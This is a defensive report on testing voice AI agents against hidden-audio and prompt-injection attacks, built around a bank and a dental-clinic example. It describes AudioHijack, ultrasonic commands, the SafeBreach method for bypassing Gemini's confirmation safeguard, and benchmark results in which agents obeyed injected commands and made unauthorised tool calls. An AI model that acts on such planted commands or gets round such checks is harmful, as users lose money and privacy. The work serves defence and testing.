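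Disclosure can still help in these cases, because the vendor can warn developers, add a confirmation step to its own applications or choose a better microphone for the next model. But notifying the vendor does not by itself make it safe to release attack code later, and it does little to settle whether a tool should include a generator.

### Two decisions about release

Chen and colleagues and Ling and colleagues faced much the same choice within months of each other and made different decisions.

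| | AudioHijack | Sirens' Whisper |
|---|---|---|
| Vendors told before publication | Yes | Yes |
| Code for making the hidden signal | Released | Withheld |
| Example audio | Released | Released |
| Main reason given | Awareness and better defences outweigh the risk | Prevent misuse before defences are in place |

Chen and colleagues acknowledge the danger of publishing attack methods but judge that the benefits are greater. The detectors they tried were not good enough, and their released code lets other researchers reproduce the attack and test new detectors against it. The code also gives attackers most of what they need to attack any model it supports. Chen and colleagues report no fix from either vendor that would have reduced this risk before the release.

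Ling and colleagues released the code that composes and evaluates their jailbreak prompts, along with the 50 harmful requests and saved outputs for checking the results. They withheld the part that converts speech into near-ultrasound, leaving a placeholder and a note explaining what was missing. They did this to prevent misuse and because of legal advice from an industry partner, so the decision doesn't only reflect what the researchers, two of whom work for Microsoft, thought was ethical.

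The withheld part would also be the most useful for other attacks, because it can hide any spoken command, while the prompts matter mainly for jailbreaks. Ling and colleagues therefore withheld the right part, but their paper still explains the method step by step. A specialist in signal processing could probably rebuild it, though someone without that background would have much more trouble.

They say they will release the full code once all the problems they identified have been properly addressed. This might happen for the vendors' models, but it could take many years for the microphones, so in practice the promise may mean withholding the code indefinitely.

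These decisions can be inconsistent. Kim and colleagues blacked out dangerous details in the example answers printed in their paper but published the code for making models produce such answers. The redaction protects casual readers but does little to stop an attacker.

Adapting the approach of Ling and colleagues, a testing tool's developers could publish results, describe the method and give researchers saved outputs, while leaving the signal generator out of the public version. Device makers and detector builders who need the generator could request it under an agreement that covers where they play the sound and who may have a copy. These restrictions would slow some legitimate research and would not stop a capable attacker. They would mainly hinder people who want to use hidden audio but cannot make it themselves.

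## Testing what the agent does after a hidden command arrives

A stand-in test skips the hidden signal and gives a voice agent the attacker's command in plain text or plain speech. The command always arrives, so the test measures only how often the agent acts on it. Suppose an agent carries out 4% of the malicious commands it receives. If a hidden signal gets through a quarter of the time, the chance of harm is 1% per attempt. Whatever equipment the attacker has, the chance can't exceed 4% unless the hidden sound also changes how the model behaves, as AudioHijack's does.

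Tests with real attack audio usually measure two things together: whether the hidden command gets through and what the agent does once it has. In *Piggybacking on Perception*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) added disguised commands to users' speech and gave the result to 11 audio-capable models with simulated tools. The attacks succeeded 49% of the time on average and 69% of the time on Gemini 3 Pro. The average ranged from 6% to 82% depending on how the researchers disguised the sound. Because the agents were the same and the commands came from the same pool, most of that spread probably reflects how well the commands got through.

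An attack succeeds only if the hidden command reaches the agent and the agent then acts on it. The success rate with the most effective disguise therefore implies that the agents acted on at least 82% of the commands that reached them, so their caution gave users little protection. The researchers worded the commands to be persuasive, and a language model helped judge the results, so another test might find a lower rate.

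Agents have done much better against typed attacks. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports on a public contest in which 464 people made over 271,000 attempts to plant instructions in material that an agent would read. About 3% of the attempts (8,648) succeeded, with rates between 0.5% and 8.5% for the 13 models. An attempt counted as a success only if the agent took the harmful action and also concealed it, which partly explains the low rates. Published figures differ so much that an owner has to test their own agent.

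### Four places to put the command

Suppose a bank is about to release a voice agent in its app. Customers can ask it for their balance, have it summarise voice messages and tell it to make transfers. The bank's testers want to know whether an attacker could make the agent send £200 to an account the customer has never paid. The testers can put the transfer command in four places.

| Where the command goes | Attack it stands in for |
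|---|---|
| The transcript, as if the customer had said it | Ultrasound or adversarial audio that the speech recogniser turns into a command |
| Plain speech during the customer's session | A command from a nearby loudspeaker |
| A second voice in a recording | An instruction hidden in a voice message or meeting |
| The result of a tool call | A recording that other software has already transcribed |

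When the command is in the transcript, the model has almost no way to tell that it didn't come from the customer. "Send £200 to this account" is an ordinary customer request, and an agent that refused it would be useless. The agent will probably make the transfer nearly every time unless something outside the model stops it, so this version of the test mainly tests the bank's application.

A command in a recording or a tool result comes from someone other than the customer, and the model may be able to detect that. Plain speech during the session is an intermediate case, because the voice may differ from the customer's but the model may not pick up the difference. Testers who use speech need to check that the agent heard the account number correctly before they score the trial.

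OWASP, a non-profit organisation that works on software security, recommends in *AI security testing* that test commands follow the path that untrusted data takes in the real product, through every filter and detector. The bank's testers should therefore leave a message in a test customer's inbox and let the agent fetch it, instead of pasting its text into the model's prompt.

An agent may also be more likely to obey a command it reads early in a task. *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* (2026) reports an experiment with GPT-4o-mini that varied which tool result contained the command. The agent obeyed in 12 of 20 trials when the command was in the first result, four when it was in the second, two when it was in the third and none when it was in the fourth or fifth. However, the paper treats only the first three results as part of the normal sequence of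 calls, so the agent may have finished before it read a command in the fourth or fifth. Testers should record whether the command reached the model and exclude the trials in which it didn't. Otherwise they count failed deliveries as safe behaviour.

### A copy of the bank with no real money

The testers need a staging copy, a separate version of the agent that customers never use. OWASP advises giving it the same model version, prompts, tools, permissions and settings as the real product. Even a small difference can make a test misleading. If the staging copy asks for confirmation above £100 and the real agent asks only above £500, a £200 transfer will trigger a confirmation request in the test but not in the real product.

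The testers replace the payment system with a simulated tool that returns a realistic receipt but moves no money. They fill the database with invented customers, balances, payees and messages. The attacker's account number should appear only in the malicious command, so that the testers can trace any transfer to that account back to the command. *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* similarly counted an attack as successful when a planted string appeared in the inputs to an action tool. In 20 trials without an injected command, its agent never used the string.

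Software outside the agent should log every tool call, with its inputs, the time and whether the application executed or blocked it. Testers can then judge each trial by the agent's actions. For example, a trial fails if the payment tool executes a transfer to the planted account. Testers should also count blocked calls to measure how often the model tried to follow the hidden command.

A rule based on the agent's words would be much less reliable. The agent might tell the customer "You have one message from your landlord" after it has already sent the £200. *Will the User Ever Know?* (2026) draws on earlier findings that an agent's text is a poor guide to what its tool calls did. It argues that benchmarks should also record whether the user could learn of the action from the final reply, since most count only whether the action happened. In the bank's case, a customer who hears about a strange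 transfer can phone to stop it, but otherwise may not find out until the next statement.

*VAmoS Bench* (2026) compares voice agents on 100 simulated phone calls, 32 of which include adversarial pressure. Its grader reads the conversation, the tool calls and their results, so it can check whether the agent verified a caller's identity before disclosing information and whether the agent did what it told the caller it had done.

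Checking only the final state of the database can also miss a problem such as a leak of private information. *μ-Bench* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested voice agents with several simulated people sharing one conversation. A session succeeded only if the agent met everyone's legitimate requests, kept their private information private and left the records in the right state. The scenarios involved groups such as families, flatmates and diners, not outside attackers.

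Even so, the four agents tested with tools made unauthorised or misattributed calls in 22% to 72% of sessions. Many of those sessions still ended correctly. When Lin and colleagues also required that the agent make no unauthorised calls, GPT-Realtime-2's success rate fell from 65.4% to 52.5%, and that of ByteDance's Seeduplex 3.0 fell from 50.0% to 26.0%. In the bank, an agent might read another customer's payee list while making a proper transfer. The balances would be right, so the breach would show up only in the call log.

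### Twelve transfers in 300 trials

Suppose the testers record 20 versions of the malicious command and place each one in a voice message, in a second voice. They run each version 15 times, because a language model can respond differently to the same input, and the simulated customer asks only for a summary. In 12 of the 300 trials, the agent makes the transfer. (These figures are invented.)

The observed rate is 4%, but another 300 trials would probably give a slightly different number. A Wilson interval, a standard way to express this uncertainty for a proportion, is

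$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

Here p̂ is the observed rate, n is the number of trials, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With p̂ = 0.04 and n = 300, the interval runs from about 2.3% to 6.9%. The testers can rule out a rate of 20%, but they can't tell whether the agent obeys one command in 40 or one in 15.

Small tests leave far more uncertainty. The agent that never obeyed a command in the fourth tool result had only 20 trials, so the 95% interval for its rate of obeying extends to 16.1%.

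The formula also assumes the trials are independent, but 15 runs of the same recording are not. Suppose nine of the 12 transfers came from one wording. The agent would have obeyed that wording 60% of the time and the other 19 about 1% of the time. An attacker who had found the effective wording would use it every time, so the 4% average would greatly understate the risk from that attacker. The bank should report the result for each wording as well as the total, and write new variations of the one that worked.

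OWASP similarly recommends reporting rates instead of a single pass or fail, and listing untested kinds of attack. The bank's list would include the hidden signal itself.

### What the agent can reach

The bank has more control over what the agent can do than over whether the model follows a hidden command. Under the principle of least privilege, an agent gets only the access it needs for its job. An agent that summarises messages and pays regular bills might be allowed to pay existing payees but not add new ones. The £200 command would then fail even if the model followed it.

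Li, Chen and Wei (2026), in *Aegis*, tested a restriction of this kind. They built simulated voice agents for a bank's call centre, an IT support desk and a delivery company, each with a database and tools. GPT-4o played the attacker and spoke openly to the agent in synthetic speech. It used five personas, such as an impatient customer or someone claiming to work for the company. For each of five kinds of attack, it made ten attempts per persona, each up to ten turns long, so each of the seven models was tested in 250 conversations.

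The researchers compared agents that could read raw records with agents that could only query an intermediate layer. An agent of the second kind might learn, for example, that a caller's security answer was correct without seeing the answer on file.

| Attack | Success with raw records | Success with queries only |
|---|---|---|
| Getting past identity checks | 9.2–18.0% | 0% |
| Extracting private data | 13.6–27.8% | 0% |
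| Gaining extra privileges | 6.4–27.8% | 3.2–14.8% |
| Planting false information or instructions | 3.6–18.8% | 7.2–15.2% |
| Wasting the agent's time | 36.8–71.8% | 44.8–71.2% |

The ranges run from the most to the least resistant model. Restricting the agent's access to data stopped attacks that depended on seeing it, which makes sense because an agent can't reveal what it never receives. It helped less against attacks meant to make the agent do something. Attempts to plant false information even became more successful on five of the seven models.

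Each zero comes from only about 50 attempts per model, so the true rate could plausibly be as high as 5%. Some of the other rates, such as 10.4%, can't be shares of 50 attempts, so it's unclear how many conversations each figure is based on. The high rates for wasting time are less alarming than they look, because an agent failed if it told a joke or answered a general-knowledge question.

Another difficulty is that a language model judged each attack from a transcript, which can show that the agent agreed to raise a credit limit but not whether it actually did. Checking that would require a log of tool calls. The bank agent's instructions also told it never to refuse to help customers, which may have made the agent easier to exploit.

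In most of Li and colleagues' attacks on the bank, the attacker started with valid login details, much as a hidden command arrives in a session that the customer has already opened. But the study did not cover hidden audio, and an attacker who hides one sentence in a recording can't argue with the agent for ten turns. Three human attackers also got past identity checks 3 to 5 percentage points more often than the automated attacker on every model, so a bank that tests only with software may underestimate what a skilled caller could do.

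The bank can test its permissions without running the model. OWASP recommends sending forged tool calls straight to the software that enforces access. If the agent may pay only existing payees, the testers can send a thousand transfers to new payees and check that every one fails. A rule that exists only in the agent's instructions would fail this test because no software enforces it.

Spending limits reduce the loss from unauthorised transfers but don't prevent them. If the bank allows £200 per transfer and sets no daily total, an attacker can repeat the command ten times and take £2,000. If the bank also sets a daily total of £200 and the customer notices after three days, the attacker can take at most £600. Testers should therefore try several small transfers in a row, across more than one session, as well as a single large one.

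### Who spoke, and whether it was an instruction

The malicious command in the voice message comes from someone other than the customer, and the bank could try to make the agent recognise that, for example by comparing voices. Liu and colleagues built a check that separates overlapping voices, compares them and blocks the input if a second speaker seems to be giving a command. It needs no prior recording of the customer's voice. It cut the success rate of their simulated ultrasound attack from 82% to 34%, and of foreign-language commands from 72% to 29%.

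The check works less well when several people are talking. The researchers tried it on 200 harmless requests in each of six places. It wrongly flagged no more than 1.5% of them at a station, on a street, on a bus and in a park, but 14% in a cafeteria and 35% in a meeting room. An attacker who clones the customer's voice could also get past it, since the check relies on the two voices being different.

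A speaker check is useful only if the tools rely on it. In Lin and colleagues' benchmark, the tools accepted whichever speaker the agent named. In one restaurant scenario, Cameron, a diner who had no permission to use any tools, asked about the size of the party. Google's Gemini 3.8 Live mistook Cameron for Avery, who did have permission, and looked up the reservation twice in Avery's name. The bank should take the customer's identity from the login and the speaker's identity from separate software, and never let the model supply either.

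The bank's application can also mark the voice message as data by labelling it as material to summarise and telling the model not to follow instructions inside it. The label is easy to add, but the model can still follow those instructions. AudioHijack usually worked even when Chen and colleagues added a warning with an example of a hijacked reply, in which a user asked for a transcript and the assistant agreed to delete all their emails.

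A stronger version would remove the transfer tool while the agent processes a recording and restore it when the customer next makes a request. Even if the model obeyed the message, it could not send money during that time. But the text of the message stays in the conversation and might influence the agent once the tool is restored. A trial that stops after the summary would miss this, so the testers should continue for several turns, with the simulated customer asking about other things, and watch for a late transfer.

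### When "yes" is not consent

Asking the customer to confirm a transfer seems like the simplest protection, but an attacker who is steering the model can also influence what it asks aloud. Voxtral-Mini's own questions did stop some of the calendar attacks.

The security company SafeBreach found a weakness of this kind in Google's Gemini voice assistant. SafeBreach's *Gemini's Secret Affair* (2026) describes how malicious instructions could reach Gemini through message notifications. Google had already added protection against instructions that wait for the user to say an ordinary word and then trigger an action. When the researcher tried such instructions, Gemini refused every time. From further tests, he inferred that the protection checked whether the user's "yes" made sense as an answer to Gemini's last question.

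He then made Gemini ask for permission in a form that users would miss or not understand, alongside a harmless question. When the user said "yes" to the harmless question, the system treated it as approval for the permission request. In demonstrations, this opened smart windows and saved false information to Gemini's long-term memory.

SafeBreach reported the problem in August 2025, and Google confirmed in November that improvements to its content classifier had stopped the attacks. TechRepublic's *Malicious WhatsApp, Slack Alerts Could Have Exposed Millions of Android Users* reports that the researchers found no evidence that anyone had used the method against real victims. The instructions arrived as text, so this was not a hidden audio attack. It still shows that a recording of a customer saying "yes" to a voice agent may not prove that they agreed to anything. A driver can't look at the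 screen to see what the assistant is really asking.

The bank could instead ask for confirmation on a second channel that the agent can't write to. When the model calls the transfer tool, the application pauses the transfer and sends the customer's banking app a notification showing the payee, account number and amount, copied from the tool call. The customer approves the transfer with a fingerprint. The agent can still say something misleading aloud, but it can't change what the notification shows.

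Suppose the testers add this step and repeat the 300 trials, with a simulated customer who rejects any payment they didn't request. The agent makes no unauthorised transfers. If the true rate were still 4%, this would happen only about once in 200,000 tests, so the step clearly helped. But the true rate may not be zero. The highest rate, p, that would still give no transfers 5% of the time satisfies

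$$(1-p)^{300} = 0.05$$

which gives p ≈ 1%. To bring that limit down to 0.1%, the testers would need about 3,000 trials without a single unauthorised transfer.

The 300 trials are also a weaker test of the confirmation step than of the whole system. If the model again tried to make a transfer in only 12 of them, the step was tested only 12 times. Even if it let through one unauthorised call in five, seeing no failures in 12 would be unsurprising. The testers can easily test the step more thoroughly by sending hundreds of forged transfers directly to the application, as they did when testing permissions.

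Another weakness is that the simulated customer always judges correctly, while a real customer may approve a payment without reading it. If 5% of customers did this, the chance of a loss after a malicious command arrives would be 4% × 5%, or 0.2%. The actual percentage has to come from a study with real people. OWASP recommends testing whether urgent wording, confusion or a long series of requests makes reviewers careless. For example, a customer who has approved eight genuine payments in a row may approve a ninth out of habit.

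Whether 0.2% is acceptable depends on the harm and on how often malicious commands arrive. OWASP says that a system fails if the harm is unacceptable given how likely someone is to present the attack, and that testers should always assume attackers know the method. The bank can run the test as if every command arrives, then estimate how hard it would be to get one into a customer's voice messages. In this example, anyone with the customer's number could easily leave a message, so the bank would have little reason to discount the result.

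### Requests that the agent should carry out

An agent that never made a transfer would pass every test described so far. Similarly, in Lin and colleagues' experiments without tools, an open-weight model called Freeze-Omni completed none of the sessions but scored 76% on a measure of fairness and respect for permissions and privacy. The researchers explain that models that lose track of earlier requests also tend not to leak anyone's information or exceed their authority.

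The results for audio attacks have the same problem. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had the lowest attack success rate of the 11 models that Liu and colleagues tested, at 27%. But it also carried out only 42% of ordinary requests when there was no attack, compared with 93% for Gemini 3 Pro. Some of the attacks may have failed only because the model has difficulty following instructions.

*TACT-Bench* (Hashemi Rad, Wu and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by pairing every adversarial task with at least one harmless counterpart. Its measure combines whether the agent refuses the forbidden action with whether it can do the matching legitimate work. The tasks involve a user trying to manipulate the agent rather than hidden audio, but the bank can pair its trials in the same way.

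| Malicious trial | Matching legitimate trial |
|---|---|
| A voice message tells the agent to pay £200, and the customer asks only for a summary | The customer asks the agent to pay £200 to the same kind of account |
| A second voice orders a transfer during the session | The customer orders a transfer while a television is on |
| A message contains an attacker's account number | A landlord's message contains new account details, and the customer asks the agent to pay the rent to that account |

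The landlord's message is the hardest case. A rule that blocks anything mentioned in a recording would stop the rent payment, even though the customer wants the agent to use those details. A rule that lets the customer pass on a request would allow the payment, but would also allow one to a fraudster posing as the landlord. With confirmation on the phone's screen, the customer can check the account number but not whether the landlord sent it. The bank might need to compare the name given with the account holder's, as it would for any new payee.

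A blocked request can also affect later legitimate ones. In the restaurant scenario, Gemini 3.8 Live tried to read the reservation on behalf of a diner called Blake, who wasn't allowed to see it. After the system denied that call, the agent refused Blake's request to split the bill, which was allowed. The bank's testers should therefore include sessions in which a genuine request follows a blocked one.

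Suppose the bank runs 300 legitimate trials with every control switched on, and the agent wrongly blocks or abandons six, or 2% (95% interval about 0.9% to 4.3%). If customers make 10,000 genuine transfer requests a day, the agent would turn away about 200, and possibly more than 400. Many of those customers would phone the bank, and some would stop using the agent.

The bank might then skip confirmation for payments under £20 to existing payees. That would spare customers most of the inconvenience but leave those payments open to a hidden command, so the testers would have to run both sets of trials again.

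## What stand-in tests miss, and when real attack audio is justified

None of the bank's trials uses a hidden signal, so they all assume that hiding a command would not make the agent more likely to act on it. A stand-in test measures q_plain, the chance that the agent acts on a command that arrives openly. A real attack succeeds with probability d × q_hidden, where d is the chance that the hidden command is delivered and q_hidden is the chance that the agent acts on it once delivered. The stand-in result is a reliable upper limit on the attacker's success rate only if q_hidden is no larger than q_plain. An agent that obeys the plain command has a real weakness whether or not this condition holds, so the doubt is about agents that pass the test.

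### Where a plain command is a fair substitute

In a cascade, the language model receives only text, so q_hidden and q_plain are equal if the hidden signal produces the same sentence that the tester types. But real attacks often produce slightly wrong sentences. At a word error rate of 3%, which is within the range that Ling and colleagues measured, a 30-word command would be transcribed correctly only about 40% of the time if the errors were independent. Testers should therefore also type some versions with a missing word or a wrong digit, because an agent might question a garbled request that it would have accepted without the errors.

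Some cascades also pass on more than words, such as a confidence score or a speaker label. The tester then has to supply the values a real attack would produce, and may not know them. The tester can reasonably try the whole range instead. If the agent makes the transfer only when the confidence score is above 0.9, the remaining question is whether the recogniser would give a real attack a score that high.

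### Where adversarial audio does more than deliver words

The substitution is much weaker for audio-language models. A spoken command works only on a model that follows spoken instructions, while AudioHijack forces the start of the reply and, as Chen and colleagues point out, doesn't need the model to follow speech. One of their targets, Gemma-3n, analyses recordings but doesn't hold spoken conversations. A model like that might ignore every command a tester speaks and get a perfect score, even though altered audio could still hijack it.

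The error could be large. In an invented example, an agent obeys 2% of plain commands but 60% of those delivered by adversarial audio. If half of the attacks get through, the attacker succeeds 30% of the time. The real gap between the two rates is hard to estimate because Chen and colleagues give no matching results for plain speech, but passing a stand-in test does not put an upper limit on the risk for this kind of model.

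Even ordinary speech can give different results from text. *Now You Hear Me* (2026) tested the same jailbreak prompts as text, in a neutral synthetic voice and in a commanding one. The neutral voice raised the success rate by 3–5% over text, and the commanding voice added another 10–20%. The effect was less clear with human recordings. The prompts worked on GPT-4o 50% of the time as text, 45% in a plain voice and 55% in a commanding one, but there were only 20 prompts, so a five-point difference is a single prompt. Tone seems to help prompts that already work, since harmful requests without jailbreak wording nearly always failed in any tone. Testers who use speech should still try several voices, because one flat synthetic voice may understate the risk.

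A stand-in test can also miss the harm done by attacks that fail to hijack the agent. Liu and colleagues played disguised commands over users' requests and recorded whether the agents still did what the users had asked. On average, the 11 models completed 76% of requests without an attack and 25% with one. Whispered commands hijacked the agents only 6% of the time, but the agents completed just 23% of users' requests during the whispering. Other loud interruptions might cause some of the same disruption, but a test with typed commands would never reveal it.

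A tester can get closer to AudioHijack's effect without making any audio by writing the beginning of the model's reply and having the model continue it, which some interfaces allow. The tester could begin the reply with a sentence agreeing to email the calendar, then see whether the agent finishes the task, asks the user or stops. In the calendar attack, Voxtral-Mini acted roughly two thirds of the times it agreed to, and this test would estimate how often another agent does the same. The test leaves out the attack audio, which may keep drawing the model's attention as it writes, so an agent that recovers in the test might not recover from the real attack.

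### The least hazardous test for each question

Stand-in tests cannot answer four questions because these concern the audio signal rather than the command. Only one of the four clearly requires new attack audio.

| Question | Least hazardous adequate test | What it leaves unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Does the microphone reject ultrasound? | Steady ultrasonic tones | Whether a recogniser would understand any speech that gets through |
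| Does a detector catch adversarial or ultrasonic audio? | Published samples, and speech distorted by software | Whether it catches attacks nobody has published |
| Does a defence survive an informed attacker? | New adversarial files with a harmless target, on an isolated copy | Whether a more skilled attacker would succeed |
| How likely is delivery? | Sound-level measurements and harmless marker tones | Whether a signal built for that route would survive it |

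Tones can replace a command in the microphone test because the squaring works on any sound. *SUAD* treats an ultrasonic attack as the sum of two parts, a voice carried on ultrasound and a plain ultrasonic tone, which the microphone mixes together to recover the voice. An engineer can replace the voice with a second plain tone. The squared term then gives

$$B\,(\cos\omega_1 t + \cos\omega_2 t)^2 \;\rightarrow\; B + B\cos\bigl((\omega_1-\omega_2)\,t\bigr)$$

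once the filter has removed the high frequencies. If the tones are 1,000 Hz apart, the recording contains a 1,000 Hz whistle that nobody in the room heard, and its strength shows how well the microphone would recover a command. No assistant obeys a whistle. The engineer should play each tone from its own loudspeaker, because a single loudspeaker could produce the whistle itself.

Ning, Wang and Tang (2025), in *MetaGuardian*, tested a 3D-printed filter that clips over a microphone, and played attack audio only after two other tests. They first used an ultrasonic measuring microphone to find out how much ultrasound got through, and found that some layouts of the filter worked in only part of the band. They then checked that devices fitted with the filter still understood ordinary commands.

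Measurements like these can help predict how close an attacker would need to be. In simulation, the filter let through less than 15% of the ultrasound between 16 and 40 kHz. If that figure refers to sound pressure, the recovered command would have about 2% of its former strength, because its strength depends on the square of the pressure. An attacker could make up the loss by moving 6.7 times closer, so an attack that had worked from four metres would now need to come from 60 cm. The calculation doesn't show whether a recogniser would understand the recovered command.

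The published samples from Chen, Ling and their colleagues are a sensible start for testing detectors. They suit detectors that examine the sound, but are less suited to those that examine a model's attention. A clip tuned to one model may not shift attention in another, leaving the detector nothing to find.

A detector that looks for the residue of ultrasonic injection doesn't need ultrasound at all. The developer can take a recording of ordinary speech, m, and use software to compute

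$$m + \tfrac{1}{2}m^2$$

which is what the simple microphone model predicts, apart from a constant and a change of volume. The result is audible, slightly distorted speech that is useless as a hidden attack. Real microphones add other distortions, so a detector that passes still needs a trial on the hardware. Ning and colleagues warn that detectors often fail to carry over from one microphone to another. They also note that smart speakers from Amazon, Apple, Xiaomi and Huawei don't give outsiders access to their audio, which means that only the manufacturer can run this trial on the finished product.

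Testing a defence against an attacker who knows how it works means searching for audio that beats it, so this test has no harmless substitute. Old attacks can't replace that search. The MetaGuardian filter stopped five published adversarial attacks at the distances where they usually work, but those attacks date from 2018 to 2024, before the filter existed, so none was designed to get past it.

OWASP sets out an order for such a search. Testers begin with full access to the model if a real attacker could have it, then try using only the model's outputs, then audio made on a similar model. They fix in advance how far the audio may differ from a normal recording, for example in decibels, and stop when they have put in more effort than the likely attacker would. The defence fails if they find one workable clip with unacceptable consequences. If they find nothing, how much that shows depends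 on how skilled they are. The safest version of the search uses audio files rather than a loudspeaker.

A tester can estimate whether hidden signals would survive delivery in a file by adding faint tones to a harmless recording, sending it by the route a customer's voice message would take, and comparing the result with the original. If compression removes the tones, it will probably damage many hidden signals too, though an attacker can design audio to withstand compression. One measurement won't cover every attack sent over the air. Liu and colleagues found that inaudible attacks weakened more with distance than foreign-language commands, which people could hear but might not understand.

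### Conditions for making real attack audio

Making attack audio is justified only when safer tests have left a question unanswered and the answer would change what someone does. For example, a company that will add a confirmation step regardless of the result doesn't need to make the audio.

The team should own everything it attacks or have written permission from whoever does. A voice agent can have several owners, since one company may make the phone, another supply the model and a third run the application. The permission should name the systems, the dates and the techniques, because a supplier that agreed to "a security test" may not have meant to allow an attack on its model.

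The isolation a test needs depends on how the audio reaches the agent. If the audio is supplied as files, the test needs a separate copy of the agent with simulated tools and no connection to real inboxes. If it is played through a speaker, the test needs a closed enclosure. Before playing any command, the team should play a plain tone inside the enclosure at the planned level and measure how much sound escapes.

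The target phrase should be harmless, such as a request for the time, but about as hard to trigger as the attack it stands in for. Chen and colleagues' transferred audio made Voxtral-Small claim it couldn't hear far more often than it made the model relay an exact web link. A team that chose the first kind of target would overstate the risk of phishing, and one that chose the second could miss easier attacks. To test tool misuse, the team can target a call to a dummy tool that has no effect but requires inputs as long and exact as a real tool's.

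The team also needs the skill to make a working attack, because a badly made one fails and makes the defence look strong. OWASP recommends combining expertise in machine learning with experience of attacking systems, and ultrasonic work also needs someone who understands acoustics. An undefended device can serve as a control. If the audio fails there too, its failure on the defended device isn't evidence that the defence works.

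The team should list every clip, label each file as attack audio, restrict who can open it and set a date for deleting it. That date should come after the retest, because the team may need the clips to check a fix. The team can keep logs and transcripts, which let a reviewer check the results without replaying the attack. If the test finds a flaw in another company's product, the team should report it through coordinated disclosure.

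Recent research offers partial precedents. Ling and colleagues worked in a controlled laboratory, avoided participants' own devices and accounts, and withheld their signal generator. Liu and colleagues tried selected attacks on a commercial Doubao phone with human volunteers and reported their findings to the vendors. Both teams set most of their own limits. Neither project offers a way for outside companies to apply for access to attack audio, and as of October 2026 there seems to be no well-known scheme that does.

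### A small firm with a booking agent

A firm with three dental clinics might rent a voice agent to answer the phone. The agent can book, move and cancel appointments. At night it also processes voicemail, with nobody listening. The owner has read about AudioHijack and wonders whether to commission a test with real attack audio.

A caller has little reason to hide a request, just as at a call centre. The voicemail is a better target, because a receptionist who plays a message in the morning would hear an open request but might miss a hidden one.

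The firm can assume the worst about the model and set both d and q_hidden to 1. The loss then depends on how much damage the application allows. If each voicemail can cancel one appointment and the application accepts ten voicemails a night from one number, an attacker could cancel ten appointments. At £60 each, that is £600 a night, or more with several numbers. The firm asks the supplier to change the rule so that a voicemail can only add a request to a list for staff to approve, which would limit a successful attack to wasting a few minutes of staff time. The firm then has the supplier test the change by sending a few hundred forged cancellations to the booking system from the voicemail account, and every one should fail.

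This limit holds however the attacker alters the sound, so testing with real attack audio would add almost nothing. But the limit doesn't cover what the agent says. A hijacked agent could still write a false summary of a patient's message, and no permission check would stop it. Staff can play back any message that mentions pain or bleeding, and the firm can ask the supplier which model the agent uses and whether anyone has tested that model with adversarial audio. If the supplier can't answer, the firm has a reason to choose another supplier, but not to make the audio itself, because it lacks the staff to do it well and has no right to attack a model it only rents.

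### A manufacturer validating a microphone

A company about to order a million microphones for its smart speakers is in a different position. The supplier says the microphones reject ultrasound. If that is wrong, no software update can replace them, and the people who buy the speakers can't check the claim.

The engineers first run the two-tone test on 30 microphones from different batches and compare the whistle with the one from the company's current model. They repeat it on assembled speakers, because the case and the opening above the microphone also change the sound. They also test quiet speech from across a room, because the iPhone 6 Plus resisted ultrasound but, as a trade-off, picked up its owner's voice poorly.

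If the whistle stays far below the microphone's own noise even at the highest ultrasound level the company considers realistic, the engineers can reasonably stop, because a command that quiet is very unlikely to be intelligible. If the whistle is faint but measurable, real attack audio is justified, because the company's decision to place the order depends on whether the recogniser would identify words, and the tones can't show that.

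The team puts a speaker in a sealed enclosure, with no customer account and no connection to other devices, and sends it an ultrasonic request for the time. As a control, the team runs the same test on a speaker with the old microphone. The team then makes ten attempts on each of 30 new speakers, and none responds.

A speaker that ignores the first attempt will probably ignore the next nine too, so the test is closer to 30 trials than 300. With no responses in 30 trials, the calculation used for the bank's confirmation step gives an upper limit of about 9.5% on the share of vulnerable speakers, rather than 1%. In an order of a million, up to 95,000 speakers could still respond. To lower the limit to 1%, the team would need about 300 speakers, with only a few attempts on each. Testing that many with real attack audio is a lot of work, so the engineers could run the two-tone test on all 300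 and use the spoken command only on the speakers with the loudest whistle.
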